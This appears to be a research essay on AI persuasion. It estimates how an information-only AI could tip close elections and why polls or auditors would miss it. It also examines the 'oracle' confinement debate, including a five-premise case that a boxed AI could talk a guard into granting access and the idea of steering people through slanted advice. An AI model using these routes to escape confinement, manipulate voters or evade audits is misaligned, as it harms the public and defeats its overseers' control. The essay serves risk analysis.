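Some evidence suggests that authors adapt. In a 2021 study of 12.7 million tweets, William Brady and colleagues found that users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage went on to express more of it. Facebook began giving more weight to comments and shares in 2018. A Polish political party told the company that it had raised the proportion of its posts that were negative from half to 80% because of the change, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. The party estimated these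 figures itself and may have had other reasons to go negative.

Munger considers the feedback that audiences give to authors "by far the largest effect" of social media. But an algorithm is responsible for only part of that feedback. Authors would notice which posts got the best response even in a chronological feed, and ranking adds to the feedback by showing successful posts to more people.

Experiments that change the feeds of individual users cannot detect this effect, because the treatment and control groups read posts by the same authors. Suppose ranking by engagement has led authors to make 15% of their posts hostile instead of 10%, and the algorithm then favors hostile posts, so they make up 20% of what users see. If an experiment switches some users to a chronological feed, the share of hostile posts they see will fall from 20% to 15%. If the whole platform had always been chronological,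 the share would have been 10%. The experiment therefore measures only half of the algorithm's effect, and a larger sample would not correct this.

Clementson points out that this could explain how ranking could do serious harm even if feed experiments correctly find little change in users' opinions. That is possible, but a null result is not evidence of a hidden effect. To measure one, a platform could randomly vary how much reach authors get for the same kind of post and track what they write next. It could also change the ranking for whole countries or language communities at once, so that authors and their readers experience the change together.

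## A worked estimate for one close election

Take a state where 5 million people vote and one candidate is on course to win by 0.5 percentage points, or 25,000 votes. An information-only AI that favors the other candidate changes the margin by

2 × voters × share reached × net share of those reached who switch

The 2 is there because each switch changes the margin by two votes, as in the formula for biased search results. "Net" means that people who move the wrong way count against those who move the right way. If the AI reaches 40% of voters, or 2 million people, the results are:

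| Net switching rate (points) | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

Of these three rates, only 2 points reverses the result. The break-even rate is 0.625 points, or one person in every 160 reached.

### Which results support each rate

A switching rate of 0.1 points is a cautious guess for political ads in a presidential race, and the true rate could be higher. Taken at face value, the turnout effects of Acronym's eight-month campaign were equivalent to a switching rate of about 0.05 points, not counting any minds the ads changed. The experiment that removed political ads from Facebook could not rule out a rate as high as 2 points.

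The best support for the 0.5-point estimate is the arrival of Fox News, which raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points. That is an average over whole towns, including people who never watched, so the effect on viewers was larger. But viewers had up to four years of exposure to the channel.

A rate of 2 points is hard to justify in a prominent race. One biased search moved undecided Indian voters by 3.6 points, but if only a tenth of the people reached are undecided, and nobody else moves, the rate across everyone is about 0.4 points. Chatbots moved Americans by 2 to 3 points between Harris and Trump, but those points were on a preference scale, which does not convert directly into votes. The highest rate is more plausible when most voters have no firm preference.

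Many of the larger effects do not belong in this calculation. A 40% loss of clicks is a change in attention. The people whom chatbots persuaded to sign petitions mostly agreed with the petitions already. X's algorithm moved opinions on some issues by 5 to 7 points without changing how people felt about the parties.

### Changing one input at a time

| Case | Rate of 0.1 | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 2 |
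|---|---|---|---|
| 40% reached, as above | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 8% reached | 800 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 77% reached | 7,700 | 38,500 | 154,000 |
| 40% reached, effect fades before polling day | 1,500 | 7,700 | 31,000 |
| 40% reached, a rival undoes half the switches | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The two alternative figures for reach come from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information in October 2026, although about half use chatbots for something. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% see these summaries at least sometimes. Most of those searches presumably have nothing to do with an election, so 77% is an upper limit on the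 summaries' political reach.

The row for fading is based on the chatbot conversations about college tuition, whose effect fell from 13 points to 5 within a month. This correction applies only to effects measured right after a message. Fox News's effect was measured in actual votes, so it already includes any fading.

**Messages from the other side.** The switching rate is the net effect after the two sides' messages partly cancel out. The results for Acronym's ads already reflect this competition, but most chatbot and search experiments had no opposing campaign, so their results need to be adjusted downward.

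In the online search experiment, the proportional effect was about twice as large among people who knew little about the candidates as among those who knew them well. Doubling the 0.5-point rate would change the margin by 40,000 votes, enough to reverse the result. The same AI could therefore fail to change the result of a presidential race but succeed in a race for state treasurer on the same ballot.

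Bringing out one more supporter adds one vote to the margin, while persuading an opponent's voter to switch adds two. Suppose the AI reaches 2 million eligible adults, half of them on each side, and reminds only its own candidate's supporters to vote. Facebook's 2010 effect of 0.39 percentage points would then add 3,900 votes to the margin. Reminding all 2 million would bring out 7,800 people but leave the margin unchanged. Influence on close friends could raise the targeted gain more than fivefold, to about 22,000 votes, if the Facebook study's uncertain estimate is right and the friends support the same candidate.

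### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter costs $100 with an ordinary video ad and $48 to $74 with a chatbot. For the ad, they divided a price of 5 cents per viewing by an effect of 0.05 percentage points. For the chatbot, they divided the cost of a conversation, $2.39 to $3.68 depending on how they recruited people, by the 5-point effect that remained after a month.

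The comparison favors the chatbot because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in ordinary life, while an ad keeps only 1%, the lowest of their experts' guesses. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also found that paid survey participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta.

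Facebook ads could also cost less than $100 per vote. They cost $25.10 per thousand showings in 2020, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute. The upper limit from the experiment that removed political ads was 30 net votes per $1,000, so each net vote cost at least $33.

The 12,500 switches needed in the example would cost a chatbot campaign between $600,000 and $925,000 at Chen and colleagues' prices, if each persuaded person switches candidates. A serious campaign could afford that, but it could not find enough people willing to talk to the chatbot. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the $1 offer on Meta wrote at least two messages. If all 5 million voters saw the offer, about 44,000 would do so, and a 5-point effect would persuade 2,200 of them, changing the margin by 4,400 votes. Prolific, the survey platform where conversations were cheapest, had only about 110,000 active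 users in the whole country.

A more persuasive chatbot would help only a little. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models beat campaign ads, whereas the 2025 study had found the two about equal. On college tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20 points, about half more than the 13.5 points from a campaign video. These effects are immediate, and the study did not measure how long they last. If the lasting effect had also grown by half, the Meta campaign would change the margin by about 6,600 votes instead of 4,400.

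Models from different companies also vary much less in persuasiveness than channels do in reach. In the second of the 2026 experiments, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved people by 18.7 points, about 1.6 times the 11.8 points for the least persuasive, Grok 4. The share of adults who see AI summaries is nearly ten times the share who ask chatbots about the election.

A company that already runs a popular assistant does not have this recruitment problem. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points, the company would need conversations with 250,000 people, or 5% of the state's voters, to produce 12,500 switches. That is a smaller share than the 8% of adults who already ask chatbots about elections. But those people are spread across several companies' products, and preferences between well-known candidates move less than opinions on tuition fees.

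Some users ask for advice that could change their vote. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news article on the same survey, reports that 40% of the people who use chatbots for this purpose wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. In the example, that would be about 160,000 voters, and the assistant would have to switch nearly 8% of them to reverse the result. The true number of voters is probably smaller, because younger adults are more likely to ask chatbots about elections and vote less often.

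### An estimate for a Danish voting app

Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, made a similar calculation for an app that recommends candidates. Voters and candidates answer the same 29 questions, and the app ranks candidates by how close their answers are to the voter's. The ranking depends partly on the distance the app sets between "agree" and "strongly agree". In the paper's simulations, changing that distance changed the top-ranked party for between 9% and 26% of voters, depending on the distance chosen.

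About 62% of eligible Danes used such apps before the 2022 election, and 45% of users in another study reported following the advice. Applying both rates to the 2026 turnout gives about 1 million voters whom the apps influence. If 9% to 26% of them changed party, between 91,000 and 262,000 votes would move, equivalent to roughly 4 to 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark.

In the formula above, the reach is 62% and the switching rate is between 4 and 12 points, much higher than the rates for ads or television. Knudsen and colleagues call their numbers loose upper bounds. They counted every switch, including those that cancel out between parties, and assumed that influenced voters would follow whatever new recommendation they got. The reach also covers all such apps, so one app could not move this many votes alone. Still, a higher rate than for ads is believable because people who use the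 app have asked whom to vote for.

### Comparison with real margins

Elections as close as the example are not unusual. The 2020 margins below come from Pew Research Center's *It's not just 2020*. In Mississippi, 5,611 votes separated the candidates (Higham 2026, *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*).

| Contest | Margin (points) | Switching rate needed at 40% reach (points) |
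|---|---|---|
| Georgia, president, 2020 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Arizona, president, 2020 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mississippi, Senate, 2026 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Wisconsin, president, 2020 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pennsylvania, president, 2020 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

NPR (2020) put Joe Biden's combined lead in Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin at 44,000 votes, and the final count was nearer 43,000. If about 21,500 Biden voters, distributed as needed across the three states, had switched to Donald Trump, the Electoral College would have tied. An AI that reached 40% of voters and moved 0.5% of them from Biden to Trump would have flipped Georgia and Arizona but not Wisconsin, and Biden would still have won.

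The 2024 election was less close. The Nation (2024) quotes the analyst Dave Wasserman's figure of 229,766 votes for the combined margin in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Reversing the result would have required about 115,000 voters to switch sides. If the AI changed the votes of 0.5% of the people it reached, it would have had to reach 23 million people, more than voted in the three states.

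These comparisons use margins that nobody knew in advance. Suppose the race looks tied before polling day, but the final margin could easily differ from the forecast by 4 points (a standard deviation of 4). If an AI shifted the margin by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 points, the chance of winning for the candidate it favors would rise from 50% to about 54%. A shift of 80,000 votes would raise it to about 66%. An AI could therefore decide an election, but it couldn't count on doing so. If it influenced hundreds of close races, it would probably change the winner in some of them.

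### Tipping a contest and controlling opinion

To reverse the result in the example, the AI has to change the votes of 0.25% of the electorate. Such a small change can decide the election only because the other 99.75%, voting as they would have anyway, are almost evenly split.

Bringing most of a population to a chosen view takes far more power than swinging a close election. Suppose 30% of the same voters support a policy and the AI wants 60% to support it. It has to convert a net 1.5 million voters, 120 times as many as it needs to swing the election. If it reaches 40% of voters, it must convert a net 75% of those it reaches, while the highest rate in the table is 2%. It also has to keep them convinced as the effect fades and opponents respond.

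An AI that can tip close races has little control over which candidates have a chance of winning. It can help one of two candidates whom parties and voters have already made competitive, but it cannot elect someone with 20% support. The two competitive candidates may differ greatly on policy, so an AI with little control over opinion could still have large effects on what the government does.

### What an outside observer could notice

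Polls would almost certainly miss all three shifts. A change of 80,000 votes in the margin raises the favored candidate's share by only 0.8 points, and a change of 20,000 raises it by 0.2. Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults had a margin of error of 1.5 points. Reliably detecting a 0.8-point shift would take two perfectly random polls of about 60,000 people each, one before the influence began and one after. Detecting a 0.2-point shift would take hundreds of thousands of people in each poll.

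Real polls have other errors too. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, points out that people are bad at predicting whether they will vote and that fake respondents are getting into cheap online surveys. Even if both polls were perfect and showed support jumping from 30% to 60%, the cause might still be unclear, because polls like these measure only the change in opinion.

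Public voting records can help observers detect an effect on turnout, but not an equally large effect on which candidate people choose. In either case, observers need to know who was exposed to the influence and who was not, and usually only the company has that information.

Checking what a system shows people is much easier. Powermeter needed only 85 volunteers to measure how the order of results changes clicks, and a similar panel could record whether a search engine keeps putting one candidate's pages first. Knudsen and colleagues had no data from real voters, but the publisher of the Danish app gave them the candidates' answers. They also knew the app's matching rule, so they could run it themselves and see whom it recommended.

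Chatbots are harder to check because their conversations are private and differ from user to user. Auditors can pose as voters and compare the answers they get, which would expose an assistant that favors one candidate with everybody. They could easily miss an assistant that favors a candidate only with the few users it expects to persuade. The model that gave harmful encouragement to 2% of its simulated users and behaved properly with the rest was similarly selective.

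## What the evidence means for plans to confine an AI to answering questions

To tip a close election, an information-only AI would have to change what thousands of people chose to do. One proposal in AI safety treats this dependence on people as a safeguard, because a powerful AI that can only answer questions affects the world only when a human acts on an answer. The usual objection is that a capable enough AI could talk someone into acting, for example by giving it more access. None of the persuasion experiments tested this directly, so they do not settle the dispute. But together with the evidence on trust, they suggest that an AI's strongest influence may come from advice that people have good reason to follow.

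### Oracles and leaks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. Its designers could let it write at length or restrict it to a single yes or no. The restriction would leave it much less room to influence the reader but would also make it less useful.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thinks an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks, but has no goals of its own, might pose fewer risks than an autonomous AI, at least with a responsible person in charge. He thinks such an AI could be a useful first step but doubts it would be a lasting solution, because people will probably go on to build AIs with abilities like their own, and then more capable ones.

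For AIs that do have goals, Chalmers considers running them inside a simulated world, so that their builders can study them before letting them act on the real one. He concludes a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that nobody can observe is of no use and whatever people observe affects them. The builders would also presumably keep some way of giving the AI more access, such as an internet connection, so the AI would only have to convince them to use it. Chalmers thinks an AI vastly more intelligent than any human would get out if it wanted to and could communicate with people.

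Chalmers adds that information about humans must not reach the AI, since it could model much of human psychology from human texts. Large language models fail this condition because they learn from human writing. Almost any useful oracle would fail it too, since it would need to know about the world to answer questions about it. Still, Chalmers considers imperfect confinement worthwhile for early systems, and almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

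In 2002, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that the human guard is the weak point. He played a confined AI in two text conversations with people who doubted that words could make them release it, and both released him. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There were only five games, and outsiders can't judge the arguments because the conversations remain secret.

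### The objection in five premises

Written out in full, the objection to confinement runs as follows:

1. An AI that answers questions affects what people do.
2. Some of these people can give it access, money or power that it lacks.
3. It can find words that would lead at least one of them to do so.
4. It will use those words.
5. Nobody else will prevent or undo the result.

If all five are true, restricting an AI to speech does not restrict it to small effects.

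Few people would dispute that answers affect behavior, since an oracle that never changed what anyone did would be useless. People can also give an AI more access, as companies already do when they connect their models to tools. They did this because the tools made the models more useful, and no AI had to persuade them. Chalmers had noted that many of the benefits of advanced AI may depend on such access.

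### Could it find the right words?

The measured effects of persuasion are mostly averages over crowds, and many of them are small. A small average matters less if the AI needs only one person. If each person has a probability p of giving in, and the AI approaches n people whose decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that any one person gives in, is 0.1%. The chance that at least one of 1,000 people gives in is then 63%, though most readers of a study that found one such person in 1,000 would call the effect negligible. If only five people can grant the AI what it needs, the chance falls to 0.5%. The number of people who both have contact with the AI and can help it therefore matters as much as how persuasive it is.

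Many attempts on one person can be much less likely to succeed than one attempt on each of many people. Suppose 1% of people would give in at the first attempt and the rest never would. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen person have only a 1% chance of success, while one attempt on each of a hundred people has a 63% chance. Repeated attempts help the AI only if they wear the person down or let the AI find an argument the person had not considered. Repeated biased searches, for example, had diminishing effects.

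An AI could also look for the most susceptible people. A chatbot trained on simulated users learned to do this, but in real conversations about politics, personal data has added little persuasive power. Finding people already inclined to agree may work better than tailoring the argument, since the chatbots that promoted petitions got most of their extra signatures from people who already supported the cause.

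The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies similar reasoning to the heads of AI companies, calling them the most obvious targets. It suggests they may be unusually susceptible because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to favor what they helped create. That is a guess about a few individuals, but it fits the petition results, and the person most likely to give an AI more power may be someone who already wanted to.

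The experiments are much weaker evidence about a guard who does not want to release the AI. Most participants were anonymous volunteers who lost nothing by changing their answers. The actions they took, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus, required little effort or money. When researchers measured whether parents had their children vaccinated, a more demanding action, the chatbots made no detectable difference. None of the experiments asked people to break a rule they were responsible for enforcing, with colleagues watching and their jobs at stake.

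A warning alone might not protect a guard, since it made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiments. But those participants were discussing a factual claim that the AI had evidence against. A guard only has to follow a rule, and can do that without winning the argument.

Most of the measured effects faded within months. That matters a great deal for an election held later but less here, because the AI has to convince a guard only long enough for the guard to act. Fading helps if the organization can take back the AI's access, but not if the decision is irreversible.

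Future systems could be far more persuasive than the ones in these studies. The AI's lead over elite debaters seems to have come from producing more text rather than from understanding people better. This doesn't support the idea that some special sequence of words would work on anyone, but it doesn't rule out that a much more capable AI would find one. Another reason to doubt that such a sequence exists is that people whom any stranger could talk into anything would have fared badly throughout human history, so we should expect people to have some resistance to persuasion in short conversations with parties they don't trust. That resistance may protect them much less against a trusted companion or adviser.

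### Would it try, and could others stop it?

Chalmers assumes that advanced AIs have goals and admits that this may be anthropomorphism. An oracle without goals would have no reason to seek its release. It could still influence people if its training had rewarded influence, as happened with simulated recommenders that changed their users' tastes to get more clicks. None of those systems was trying to escape, so they are better evidence for the risk of unintended influence than for the risk of deliberate attempts to escape. People can also use an oracle to write propaganda for their own ends, and confinement does nothing to prevent that.

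The assumption that nobody else will intervene depends on the organization. If two people must approve any new access, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving in to the AI, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. If they share the same hopes for the AI and hear the same argument, the chance could be close to 1 in 100. A second approver therefore adds the most protection when their information and interests differ from the first approver's.

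A rule confining an AI to answering questions offers little protection if the whole organization concludes, after years of good results, that giving the AI more power is sensible, because the people in charge would then change the rule rather than break it.

### Influence through good advice

In the experiments, persuasion meant moving people toward a position someone else had chosen, whereas advice starts with a goal the person already has. A person asks an AI how to cut a company's costs or treat an illness and then carries out the answer, often because earlier answers were good.

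Advice avoids many of the losses that make persuasion weak. The AI doesn't have to find an audience, because people come to it already wanting to know what to do. The available figures on its influence, such as those for voting apps, are self-reported but high compared with the effects of ads.

Robert Epstein thinks the trust people gain in search rankings from easy questions carries over to harder ones. If the same is true of chatbots, thousands of correct answers about recipes and software, which people can check, could make them more willing to accept an answer about how to vote, which they can't check.

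A guard who releases an AI has to explain why they broke a rule, so accountability helps them refuse. But accountability can also push a manager to follow an adviser with an excellent record, because a manager who ignores the advice has to explain why, especially if the decision turns out badly.

Following such an adviser can be rational even if its advice is slanted. Suppose a manager makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 800 right alone, while the AI gets 950 right and its 50 mistakes all favor the same supplier. The manager still gains 150 good decisions by always following the AI and, without knowing which 50 are wrong, would do worse by overruling it at random. The supplier gets 50 contracts it should not have, even though nobody had to change the manager's mind.

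An AI that influences people through its advice needs to be better than a human at the work, but not at arguing. Advice therefore seems a stronger route to influence than persuasion, particularly for a highly capable system. It also gives organizations a reason to remove safeguards, because a company that checks every answer will be slower than a competitor that does not.

This influence has limits. Users choose most of the questions, and an adviser whose recommendations visibly fail will lose their trust. Keeping people from noticing the steering can also weaken its effect, as it did in the eBook experiment.

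Bostrom suggested asking an untrusted oracle for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, so that people do not have to trust it. Most advice about careers, strategy or politics is harder to check, because its quality may become clear only years later, if ever. The same difficulty arises in training, where a company can quickly find out whether people liked an answer but may need experts to find out whether it was right. A system trained mainly on whether people liked its answers will tend to become convincing faster than it becomes correct.

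Good advice can also be hard to distinguish from manipulation. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Helen King (2026) explains that Google DeepMind distinguishes rational persuasion from harmful manipulation. Rational persuasion uses facts and evidence to help people make choices that serve their own interests, while harmful manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. An adviser that gives only true facts but omits those that support the other side fits neither description well. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses a broader definition of deception that would cover this case. It includes any output that leads people to false beliefs, whether or not the system intends to mislead them.

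### Threats that need only information

In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) describes how AI could do serious damage through information without any system escaping or seizing power. He defines persuasion tools as systems that help people spread a view, including programs that analyze audiences, algorithms that select the news, and chatbots.

Kokotajlo expects political and religious movements to use these tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. Members would become more committed and harder for anyone else to reach, and the movements with the best tools would grow while the others shrank. Society would then become worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risks of AI. On this view, humanity could lose its chance to prevent a disaster years before it happens.

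He expects slow progress and better defenses, with a modest decline overall, rather than sudden or overwhelming persuasion. He argues that even a modest advantage can matter because it compounds. If two ideas start with the same number of followers and one grows 10% faster in each round of spreading, it will have 6.7 times as many followers after 20 rounds (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). The calculation assumes that nothing limits the spread and that the rival idea's supporters never get the same tools, but opponents in real campaigns usually copy whatever works.

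Research since 2020 supports some parts of Kokotajlo's account better than others. He predicted that AI would learn from large numbers of conversations which arguments work, and a model trained on past conversations made chatbots more persuasive. He also considered selective reporting a bigger problem than false news, which fits the finding that Fox viewers learned new things when researchers paid them to watch CNN. But he thought public reasoning had already deteriorated in the age of social media. The experiments on feeds give little sign that algorithms change people's general political attitudes within a few months, though they could have missed slower changes and effects on what people post.

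Kokotajlo saw only a 5% chance that this problem is more important than the standard AI alignment problem, but thought that was enough to justify more research.

Other writers on AI risk put more weight on long relationships than on campaigns. An AI companion, tutor or personal assistant might talk with someone every day for years, which would give it much more time to influence them than a single conversation does. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than advertisements do, and an AI could come to play a similar role for millions of people at once. Even if nobody intended any harm, assistants that learned from their users' approval could confirm what each user already believed, leaving people more certain of their views and less able to settle disagreements.

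This threat relies on time and trust, which makes it more plausible than a chatbot that can convert anyone in ten minutes. It is also harder to test, because the persuasion experiments rarely lasted more than one conversation and people who choose an AI companion probably differ from those who do not.

### How developers class the risk

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI defined the highest level of persuasion risk as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. No chatbot in the published experiments has come close to that level.

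The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm was not possible in the same form with older tools.
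- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria but did not explain which ones it fails. The most obvious obstacle is the requirement of severe harm. Swinging an election would not meet it directly, although the winner's decisions could. Persuasion is also usually gradual, and its effects often fade, but an election result lasts for years. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It continues to study persuasion, bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates covert influence operations.

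One critic told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than risks such as help with a biological attack. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that it studies but does not yet track.

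The second version still touches on the boxing problem. OpenAI lists, among the possible arguments that a misaligned model is safe, the claim that the model cannot cause harm because it lacks the necessary output channels. This is close to the case for an oracle, and it fails if the model can get a person to act for it. OpenAI mentions social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information, but only as one part of a research category on long-range autonomy.

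Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The new "critical capability level" applies to a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected. King calls this level exploratory. The effects in the company's own study varied by subject, so a low score in one area does not show that a model is safe in others.

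The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the level for manipulation. It also adds lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme dangers earlier, but only for some other risks and not yet for manipulation.

Google DeepMind also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person turns the model against others. It requires safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring, only when it releases a model outside the company. Critics of boxing worry instead that the AI will influence the staff who work with it before release. Google DeepMind's separate rules on misalignment cover high-risk internal use but focus on abilities such as stealth and AI research, so neither set of rules is aimed at an AI that persuades employees.

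OpenAI has since returned manipulation to its official list of risks, though not to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European rules, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives election interference as an example. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

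Monitoring is suited to detecting influence operations, which need many messages and leave a pattern that investigators can find. It is less suited to an oracle whose operators must decide whether to trust it, because a single conversation could persuade them and they might be unable to reverse the decision. Good advice that leans slightly in one direction would also be hard to detect, since each answer would look like ordinary help.
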